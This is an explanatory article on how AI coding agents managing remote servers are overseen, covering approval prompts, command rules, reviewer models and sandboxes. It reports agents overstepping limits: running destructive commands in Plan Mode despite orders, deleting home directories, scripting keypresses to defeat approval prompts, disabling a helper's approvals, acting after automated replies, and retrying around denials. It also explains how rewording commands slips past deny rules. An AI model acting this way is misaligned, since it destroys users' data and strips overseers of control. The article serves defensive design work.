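Codex and Claude Code both prompt for approval often when administering a remote server from a laptop. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex gives commands no network access by default, so every SSH command must leave the sandbox, which requires approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, `ssh server ufw status` also triggers a prompt unless a rule allows it, although it changes nothing on the server. The user sees the same kind of request for a harmless check as for the command that closes the port.

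### The Plan Mode report

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to deal with hung processes on a remote machine. In a December 2025 forum post titled *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, the user reported that the agent deleted files, killed unrelated processes and damaged a code repository. Most of this reportedly happened in Plan Mode, which should be the safest mode because the agent is only supposed to look around and propose changes.

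The details come from an incident report that the user had the agent write. It describes a deletion of log directories that made about 70 files disappear from the repository on one machine, followed by the same deletion on a second. The user then wrote, "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." The agent acknowledged this, then killed processes, including some on the machine it had been told to leave alone. The agent also quoted the instruction that Plan Mode had placed in its prompt not to make edits or run anything that wasn't read-only.

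This is a weak record of events. The agent's report opens with a request for a new dashboard feature, but the user describes a request about hung processes. The record also doesn't show which commands ran while Plan Mode was on. Cursor called the case a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforces its constraints, but also asked for request identifiers, a screenshot and confirmation that the Plan Mode indicator had been showing. The thread closed without an answer.

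Two other posts describe similar failures. An earlier one, *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, describes a plan that began executing before anybody had approved it. *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, which came later, is a complaint about edits and builds during planning. Its wording is so close to the December post's that the same person may have written both, so they may not be independent evidence.

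If the account is right, Plan Mode failed because the restriction was only an instruction to the model, and the harness still ran the forbidden commands. Anthropic documents the same kind of gap in Claude Code. In a terminal session where the user has made bypassPermissions available, the harness doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks. Claude still receives the instruction to plan without editing, but any edit or shell command it attempts normally runs without a prompt. A user can't detect this gap by asking the agent to change something in plan mode and seeing it decline, because a model that follows its instructions will decline whether or not the harness would have blocked the change.

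### What the prompt leaves out

When the harness does enforce a prompt, a person sees the command and has to work out its effect before deciding whether to approve it. In the firewall example, that person has just approved `ufw allow OpenSSH`. The next prompt shows `ufw --force enable`, which looks like the sensible next step. Neither command mentions port 2222. A prompt for `systemctl restart ssh` has the same weakness because it doesn't show whether the configuration file contains an error.

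The prompt therefore protects the connection only when the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't. The administrator who moved SSH to port 2222 would probably notice the problem, but in the example the user approving the commands is someone else, who may know no more about the port than the agent does. A one-line description of the command is little help if the agent wrote it, because it would repeat the agent's mistake.

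*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products and research, found that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow the action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 public reports in which agents misused files or could have done so. In 31 of them, an uninformative prompt was part of the cause. In one of the paper's examples, a Codex prompt for replacing one word in a file showed the user a dense shell script that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. Short commands can be just as hard to assess. A user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains, including any firewall change, without seeing it in the prompt.

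### What a useful prompt would say

A better prompt for the firewall command would show that it blocks new connections on every port except 22, and that this session uses port 2222. It would also show whether the user can reverse the change, which here requires the hosting provider's console because SSH will no longer work. The user's instruction, "do not drop my connection," would appear next to the buttons.

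The harness could collect these facts without relying on the model's description. On a server, OpenSSH records the port of the current session in the `SSH_CONNECTION` variable, and `ufw show added` lists the rules that will apply once the firewall is on. Claude Code already does something similar for code. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` itself and gives the result to the model that reviews commands in auto mode.

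Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters, focusing on requests that look harmless alone but complete something the user had forbidden. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw rows.

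Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
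| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first row to the last. Most of the drop came from adding information. The researchers were mainly interested in the last step, which changes only how the same facts are arranged. The evidence for that step is inconclusive. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the new arrangement, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

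The study also can't separate the effects of repeating the restriction and showing the log, because both appeared together. It didn't test a statement about whether the command can be undone. The support for including one comes from self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that permission systems should make reversibility clearer.

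Hossain and colleagues' monitor can report that a request breaks the user's policy, that it doesn't, or that the records are too incomplete to tell. The third result may be the most useful part of their design for the connection example. If the agent never looked up the SSH port, a log of its earlier steps wouldn't reveal the lockout. A prompt that read "SSH port of this session: not checked" would give even an inexperienced reviewer a reason to refuse.

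### Telling the model when it must ask

A model can also ask before acting, without any prompt from the harness, by ending its turn with a question. Developers can tell it when to ask. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to pause and get the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI ran the workplace tests described earlier with and without this policy.

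| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

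The policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half and Astra's by about an eighth. Sol with the policy still did worse than Astra without it, so switching models made more difference than adding the instructions. The policy worked best on transactions, which an agent can usually recognize before it makes them.

Service disruption did not decrease for either model, and the small increases are probably due to chance. The lack of improvement makes sense because an agent that doesn't expect a command to interrupt a service has no reason to ask before running it.

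OpenAI scores models on whether they ask for confirmation at the right moments when operating a computer. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for everything else that needs confirmation. The last score has hardly changed since GPT-5.2, with all seven models in the comparison scoring between 0.91 and 0.94.

The workplace tests contain traps, which may explain why Sol made unauthorized transactions in 7.4 percent of them under the policy, despite the score of 0.98 for financial transactions. An agent may reliably ask before a purchase that clearly needs approval and still make one that it wrongly believes the user has already authorized. Changing a firewall over SSH is more like the second case.

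An agent may also ask for permission and then act before a person answers. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions (81 percent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 percent). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. If the harness enforces the confirmation, the command doesn't run until a person approves it, however the model interprets the replies.

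Even an enforced prompt works only if the agent can't bypass or change it. An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview got around its prompts without changing them, by writing a script to press the approval key. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected services, turned off its per-action approval and put it on a schedule, without asking about any of this. The user had wanted an automated helper, but hadn't agreed to let it act without approval.

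### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier figure was 93 percent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse when they can read what is proposed. A plan that said "allow SSH on port 22, then enable the firewall" would give someone who knew that SSH used a different port a clear chance to object.

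Anthropic also measured how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

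The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than a server's owner would be. But a careful owner might do no better with a lockout command, which isn't obviously dangerous, unlike the command in the study. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work poorly.

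Other researchers also found that people approve many requests they should reject. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with the plainest prompt approved 55 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 86 percent in Anthropic's. Hossain's volunteers knew that reviewing was their job, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had far more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one bad command in a long day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond the user's request. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Letting users write their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action.

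### When prompts make things worse

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent prompts can reduce security, because frustrated users switch to full-access mode, where the harness blocks nothing, or write very broad rules to stop the prompts. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with all checks off.

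Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about some shell command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did.

Users do face many prompts, although both companies were promoting a replacement for prompts when they published these numbers. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 agent actions left the sandbox, and each would have interrupted the user in manual mode. At that rate, a user reaches the fiftieth prompt after about 700 actions. Somebody administering a server over SSH could reach it after 50 commands, because each command leaves the sandbox.

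The argument is much weaker against prompts for a few commands that could cut the connection than against prompts for every command. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to repeated prompts was an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. Claude Code offers an option in between, because a rule requiring a prompt for chosen commands still applies in auto mode. A user could leave routine work to the automated reviewer and keep a prompt for changes to the firewall, the routes and the SSH service, provided the rule matches the way the agent writes those commands.

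Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers missed most of the dangerous commands. That recommendation is compatible with the test result if reviewers see few prompts and know that each one concerns something serious. Someone who gets two prompts in an afternoon, both about the firewall, should be more likely to catch a dangerous command than a tester reading their fiftieth prompt, but none of these studies measured how much more likely.

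## Rules and second models that check each command

A harness can also stop a command without asking a person. It can compare the command's text with a list of rules, or pass it to a command reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks the command. Claude Code and Codex offer both and apply the rules first. A rule has the same result for the same text every time, whatever the command would do on a particular server. A reviewer can consider the user's request and the command's likely effect, but it sometimes misjudges them.

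### Allow lists and deny lists

In Claude Code, an asterisk in a rule stands for any text, so `Bash(ufw *)` on the deny list blocks every command that begins with `ufw`. Anthropic says that Claude Code splits a chain such as `cd /tmp && ufw enable` into parts. If a deny rule matches any part, the whole chain is blocked. Allow rules permit the chain only if they cover every part that isn't read-only.

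This deny rule would not have stopped the agent in the earlier firewall example, because the agent's command, `ssh server sudo ufw --force enable`, begins with `ssh`. Before comparing a command with the rule, the harness removes a few wrappers that run another command, such as `timeout`, but the documented list doesn't include `ssh` or `sudo`. The broader rule `Bash(*ufw*)` would match, but it would also block `ufw status`, which the agent needs to check the firewall's state.

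Codex treats a command as a list of words and compares the first few with each rule. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a match leads to "allow," "prompt" or "forbidden," and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest result. A rule against `ssh server sudo ufw` does not match `ssh -p 2222 server sudo ufw`, although both can change the same firewall. Users can attach examples to a rule, which Codex checks when it loads the rule, but these reveal the mismatch only if the user thinks of the second version. Codex also splits simple chains into separate commands. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex compares the whole script as a single command.

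Even with better patterns, a rule forbids a command, while the user wants to prevent an effect. If every `ufw` command were forbidden, an agent could still edit a firewall's configuration file and have the next restart apply the change. It could also run an installation script that sets up its own firewall, or restart Docker, which seems to have cut connections on SAM's machines. The University of Vermont notes that Claude Code reaches files both through its built-in file tools and through programs started from the shell, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Anthropic warns that a rule covers the form of a command Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. An agent may bypass the rule unintentionally by doing the job a different way.

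An allow list is safer because it blocks any command the user did not foresee. In `dontAsk` mode, a user could allow `ssh server sudo ufw status verbose` and a few other exact commands, and the agent could then diagnose the firewall but not change it. But the user has to predict every command the job needs, and many write very broad rules instead. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5 percent allow every shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or of those with rules.

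### What each reviewer sees

In Codex, a reviewer called Auto-review answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it examines only actions that need approval, mainly those that would leave the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness applies the user's rules, lets through read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends everything else to a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. When an agent on a laptop administers a server over SSH, nearly every command goes to Auto-review or the classifier unless a rule already allows or blocks it.

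Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's documentation describe quite different views of the session.

| Information | Auto-review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's earlier commands | Relevant ones | Yes, except simple lookups |
| Output of those commands | Relevant parts | No |
| Agent's messages to the user | Yes | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
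| Facts the reviewer looks up itself | Occasionally, with read-only checks | No, but the harness supplies some, such as `git status` |

Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes outputs because they may contain hidden hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

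Auto mode also suspends allow rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one for every `python` command, because commands that matched them would skip the classifier. Anthropic's published examples of suspended rules don't include `ssh`, so a user who once approved all commands beginning with `ssh server` is safer deleting that rule than assuming the classifier still checks those commands.

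### What the reviewers block

OpenAI designed Auto-review to block four kinds of action: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and taking destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. Auto mode has a much longer list, and the items closest to server administration include production deployments, changes to shared infrastructure, DNS records or security certificates, and flags that switch off a safety guard.

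Neither company's published list mentions enabling a firewall or restarting SSH. A command that causes a lockout can also appear to strengthen security, since a firewall that blocks every port except 22 is stricter than no firewall. The classifier might still flag `ufw --force enable` because `--force` skips the warning about SSH, but that wouldn't show the agent that the firewall allows the wrong port.

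Users can add rules in ordinary English, such as "Never enable a firewall on a remote machine before confirming which port SSH uses." Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that users can override a `soft_deny` rule by requesting the exact action, but cannot override a `hard_deny` rule. A general request doesn't count as permission, so "clean up the repo" does not authorize overwriting its history. One rule can cover many ways of writing a command, but only if the classifier recognizes that it applies.

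### What happens after a refusal

After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer approach. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. Trębacz and colleagues found that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex went on to reach an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

Claude Code also prompts the agent to find a safer path, but in most sessions the only explanation it now gives is "Blocked by classifier." For the firewall command, a reason such as "the SSH port has not been confirmed" would show the agent what to check. With only the fixed text, the agent has to guess whether the problem was the firewall, the `--force` flag or the server.

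Some models have retried actions that were refused. OpenAI ran a test that began just after Auto-review had denied an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Both products limit repeated attempts. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In unattended runs, Claude Code originally shut down at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. This avoids losing a long task over a few mistaken blocks, but it gives the agent more chances to find a harmful command that the classifier allows.

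### Error rates in both directions

A reviewer can allow a harmful command or block a harmless one. Anthropic published its first figures for auto mode in March 2026 and more in August. Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's figures for Auto-review in April.

| Reviewer | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Allowed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed 5.7% |
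| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of human testers | Allowed 11% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Allowed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Blocked 0.9% |

The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidents, because those actions came from agents trying to help. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The two products' rates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used artificial examples of overeager actions and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026, so its April figures may be out of date. Auto-review may have been right to block some of the 0.9 percent that it blocked.

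Suppose an agent sends 1,000 commands to a server and five of them, a number invented for this example, would do damage the user didn't want. The table shows the average result if the published rates applied, with the rate for harmful commands taken from the overeager tests.

| Reviewer | Harmful commands allowed | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 0.3 | 85 |
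| Auto mode, both stages | 0.9 | 4 |
| Auto-review | 0.5 | 9 |

Auto mode's first stage quickly approves or blocks each command, leaning toward blocking. A second stage reconsiders the blocked commands with written reasoning. It approves about 81 of the 85 harmless commands that the first stage blocked, but it also lets more harmful ones through. If the errors are independent, there is about a 61 percent chance that at least one of the five harmful commands gets through, so a reviewer that catches most harmful commands can still fail to protect a server over a long job.

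A block is also less likely to be correct when harmful commands are rarer. If five in 1,000 commands are harmful, about half of auto mode's blocks would be correct. If only one is, about five in six would be mistakes, and a user who noticed might start overriding blocks.

Auto mode did much better than the inattentive testers in Anthropic's study. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. These results are weak evidence of how well an administrator who knows which port SSH uses would catch such commands.

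Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

### A limit stated only in the user's message

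Auto mode takes account of limits that a user sets only in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push," the classifier blocks attempts to push code, even though its default rules would allow them. The limit remains until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. This improves on an instruction that only the agent reads, because a second model also applies it.

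However, the harness doesn't store the limit as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove the limit for both the classifier and the agent. Delegation can also weaken the limit. When an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the classifier checking the helper treats the first agent's instruction as the user's message. If that instruction omits "do not drop my connection," every step of the helper's work may look authorized. Anthropic also checks the handoff for this reason, but that check has to detect the danger in advance from a description of the task.

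The classifier can recognize a push from the command itself, but to protect the connection it has to predict what a command will do, just as the agent does. The user's other instructions may also lead it to approve a command that cuts the connection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. A request to tighten the firewall looks very much like consent to enable one. OpenAI likewise says that its reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it.

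### Predicting a network effect

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because the agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the command should run, so it may notice a risk that the agent passed over. For example, an Anthropic employee's agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the command, and the mismatch was visible from the request and the command alone.

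In the firewall example, SSH uses port 2222. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's request and the commands `ufw allow OpenSSH` and `ufw --force enable`, which together look careful. If the agent had earlier listed the server's open ports, the classifier would receive that command but not its output. Auto-review could read the output and might detect that the rule opens the wrong port. If the agent never listed the ports, Auto-review would have to look up the SSH port itself, and OpenAI says Auto-review rarely does this.

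The reviewer may also have less knowledge of networks than the agent. In April, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although OpenAI had found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks. Auto mode normally uses Claude Sonnet 5, even when the agent is a stronger model. Neither company gives an error rate for commands that cut connections, so these reviewers' judgments are most credible when the danger is visible in what they can read.

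Users can add the missing fact, such as "SSH on this server uses port 2222", to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads and that both the agent and the classifier read. They can also write a hook, a small program that the harness runs before or after a tool call, to pass selected facts, such as the current SSH port, to the classifier. Either way, users have to know beforehand which facts will matter.

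### Turning the constraint into a test

The harness can avoid much of this guesswork by testing the connection directly. Jin and colleagues cite work that argues model-based safeguards alone are not enough for high-stakes agents and proposes enforceable conditions on sequences of tool calls. The instruction "Do not drop my connection" can become two such conditions: the open session still responds, and a new login succeeds.

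For an agent on the user's laptop, the harness could run this command to test the second condition:

`ssh -o ControlPath=none -o BatchMode=yes -o ConnectTimeout=5 server true`

The first option forces a new connection instead of reusing an open one. The second stops SSH from waiting for a password, and the third limits the wait for a connection to five seconds. The final word, `true`, is a command that does nothing and reports success. A check for a firewall change could work as follows.

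1. Before the agent starts, the harness tests a new login. If this fails, the harness stops, because it could not later tell whether the agent had broken anything.
2. Before the agent enables the firewall, a hook compares the session's port with the rules about to take effect. In the example it finds port 2222 and a rule for port 22 only, and refuses the command with that explanation.
3. After each change, the harness checks the open session and tests a new login from the laptop.
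4. If the test fails, the harness tries once more in case the network was briefly interrupted. If it fails again, the harness stops the agent and tells the user which command came just before the failure.

Step 2 can prevent the lockout, but like any rule it works only if the hook recognizes the command. The test in step 3 works however the agent made the change. It would catch a login broken by a script, a restarted service or a copied folder, provided the harness runs it after everything except a short list of commands known to be read-only. Because the harness runs the test, testing continues even after compaction removes the user's instruction from the prompt.

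The test has to come from outside the server, since `ufw` lets a machine connect to itself even when it blocks everyone else. It should also use the user's account and key. At a site like MIT CSAIL, where a person has to confirm each login, the harness can't complete the test alone. Running the test too often can cause a lockout on a server that uses `ufw limit`. A successful login also doesn't show that SSH will start after the next reboot, so the test would have missed the fault in startup order that MajorsHouse found.

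The test helps most with delayed lockouts. If the open session survives `ufw --force enable`, the failed test reveals the problem within seconds, while the user or the agent can still send `ufw allow 2222/tcp` through that session. If the firewall has cut the session too, the harness can identify the command to undo but can't reach the server unless the server was already set to reverse the change by itself.

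## Sandboxes and limited privileges

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits which files, processes and networks a command can reach. A command that goes beyond those limits fails, whether the agent wrote it by mistake or on purpose. Unlike rules, reviewers and login tests, a sandbox doesn't depend on recognizing a dangerous command or noticing the damage soon afterward.

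### How the operating system enforces a limit

A program opens files, sends packets and stops other programs by making system calls to the kernel, which either carries out each request or returns an error. Before a harness runs a command in a sandbox, it sets which requests the kernel will refuse. The same limits apply to every program the command starts, and none of those programs can lift them. A prohibited deletion therefore fails whether the agent runs it directly or through a script that calls other scripts.

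Most sandboxes combine several limits. File restrictions may let a command write to one project folder and only read the rest of the disk. A separate process view shows the command only the processes inside the sandbox, so the command can't stop the server's database. A separate network view gives the command its own interfaces, routes and firewall rules, often with no link to the outside. A system-call filter blocks certain requests, such as attaching a disk or rebooting.

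Containers use these methods but share the server's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent with full administrator rights inside it controls only the simulated machine.

Windows needs different methods. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* explains that marking the project folder as "low integrity" would have affected every low-trust program on the computer, not just Codex. OpenAI's sandbox instead uses write-restricted tokens, so Windows allows a write only if both the user and a special identity attached to the command have permission.

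Network limits are harder to work with because most software projects need to download something. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex has a setup phase that installs the required packages over the network before the agent starts work. The agent then works offline by default.

A sandbox can have flaws of its own. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox during a test by exploiting an unknown vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An agent might find such a flaw while working around an obstacle, though not by accidentally deleting the wrong folder.

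### A firewall command inside a sandbox

In the earlier firewall example, the agent runs `ufw --force enable` with port 22 open, but SSH uses port 2222. Whether this blocks SSH depends on which network the command can change.

| Where the command runs | What happens | Server's firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account on the server | `ufw` refuses, because it needs root | Unchanged |
| Container with its own network and default rights | The kernel refuses the change | Unchanged |
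| Container with its own network and the right to configure it | The container's firewall starts | Unchanged |
| Container sharing the server's network, with the right to configure it | The server's firewall starts | Blocks port 2222 |
| Virtual machine | The virtual machine's firewall starts | Unchanged |
| On the server, sent over SSH from a sandbox on a laptop | The server's firewall starts if the sandbox allows the connection | Blocks port 2222 |

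An agent in a container with its own firewall can mistake that firewall for the server's. It sees that the firewall is active and tells the user so, while the server remains as open as before.

A sandbox on the user's laptop does little to protect a remote server. It can block the SSH connection, but if it allows the connection, the agent's commands run on the server, where the sandbox can't restrict them. SSH encrypts the traffic, so a network filter on the laptop can't distinguish `ufw status` from `ufw --force enable`.

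### The deleted home directories

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, developers reported that the model was deleting things they had not asked it to delete. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects several of these reports. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests."

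OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux traced the file deletions to `HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the user's home directory. According to the statement Willison quotes, the model tried to point the variable to a temporary directory, then mistakenly deleted the home directory.

Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but the agent could, for example, set `HOME` to `/tmp/build` in one command and delete `$HOME` in a later one. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the change to `HOME` is lost after the first, and the later command deletes the real home directory.

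If Codex's `workspace-write` sandbox had been on, the kernel would have blocked the agent from deleting the user's files outside the folders it was allowed to change, and the model would have received a list of errors.

Lemos's database was lost because of a decision to run destructive tests, so the mistake with `HOME` doesn't explain it. A sandbox could still have prevented the loss if the database was on another machine, because Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default.

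Accounts differ on how closely the deletions were tied to full-access mode. Sottiaux wrote that they "most commonly" happened in that mode, with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reported that they "almost always" did, and Vaughan found no reports of deletions with the sandbox or approval prompts on. The link is credible because the sandbox blocks this kind of deletion.

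A later report, in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, is harder to explain. A user says a friend's Documents folder on a Mac was emptied on September 22, the day the friend first used the Codex desktop application. The sandbox was on, and the session log shows no command that deleted the folder's contents. If the application itself removed the files, the sandbox would not have helped, because it confines the agent's commands, not the program that launches them. Something unrelated to Codex could also have emptied the folder.

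OpenAI announced its first measures in July. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) lists a revised developer message (part of the model's instructions), more guidance toward safer permission modes, and extra safeguards in the harness. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, reported that Codex now checks the target of a deletion before running it and that OpenAI had closed a way for users to turn on full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` and trained the model against destructive behavior.

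The new instructions and training make the mistake less likely. The target check can stop it only if the harness recognizes the command as a deletion. Preventing users from entering full-access mode by accident may matter more, because it keeps the sandbox on for more users. The fact that users could enter this mode by accident also weakens the argument that everyone who lost files had knowingly accepted the risk.

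Some users did choose full access. A Windows user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* turned it on because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. About a day later, roughly 240 gigabytes had disappeared from one of their drives. A sandbox that interferes with ordinary work can lead people to choose full access, which has no protection, much as frequent permission prompts do.

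Even a working sandbox lets an agent damage files in the folder it is allowed to change. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes an agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the whole workspace. According to the report, the folder's name may have been lost when one shell passed the command to another, which would have made the deletion apply to the current folder.

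Sandboxes have to cover commands that nobody meant to run. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) relays a bug report from a Codex user on Windows who asked the agent on August 4 to audit files from earlier sessions. One file contained the model's own safety instructions, which included a command that deletes the home directory as an example of what it must never run. The agent mistakenly passed the file to the Bash shell as a program. The example was in backticks, which tell Bash to run the enclosed text, so Bash ran the command.

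Vaughan writes that this error bypassed the sandbox because Bash executed the file directly. That explanation is doubtful, since an operating-system sandbox limits Bash and everything Bash starts, wherever the commands came from. It seems more likely that the sandbox was off or allowed changes to the home directory. Vaughan doesn't say which permission mode the user had chosen.

### When the task is to change the live machine

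An agent that writes code can work well in a sandbox because it needs only a project folder and a few tools. An agent that administers a live server needs the access a sandbox removes. In a container with its own network, it can't tighten the server's firewall, but if it is allowed to configure the server's network, it can also close the SSH port. The kernel can refuse all changes to the firewall, but it can't refuse only the ones the user would regret.

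Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the rights its current task needs, offers partial protection. The first step is to give the agent its own account. Otherwise, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out, the agent inherits all of the developer's rights. Willison (2025) describes how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac because its deletion command ended in `~/`, shorthand for the home directory. Under a separate account, `~/` would have meant the agent's own home directory.

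In *I Gave an LLM Shell Access to a Server* (2026), Pippett, a security engineer, describes keeping one account with administrator rights on a rented server and giving the agent another without them. From the agent's account, `ufw disable` failed with a message that the script needed root. The account also could not read the password file, install packages or stop the server's main process. The agent could still review logs and monitor the system, but it could not have installed a security update.

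An administrator can give back individual rights with `sudo`. This line in its configuration lets an account called `agent` restart the nginx web server and do nothing else as root:

`agent ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart nginx`

The word `NOPASSWD` lets the command run without a password. A request to restart SSH or change the firewall doesn't match the line, so `sudo` rejects it. The same approach could have limited the damage that lasertiger reported after asking Codex to reboot a server. Rebooting requires one command, and an account allowed to run only that command as root could not have damaged systemd.

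This protection depends on what the permitted command can do:

- Restarting Docker can disrupt the table of open connections, as apparently happened on SAM's machines, so permission to restart a single service can still cost the user a connection.
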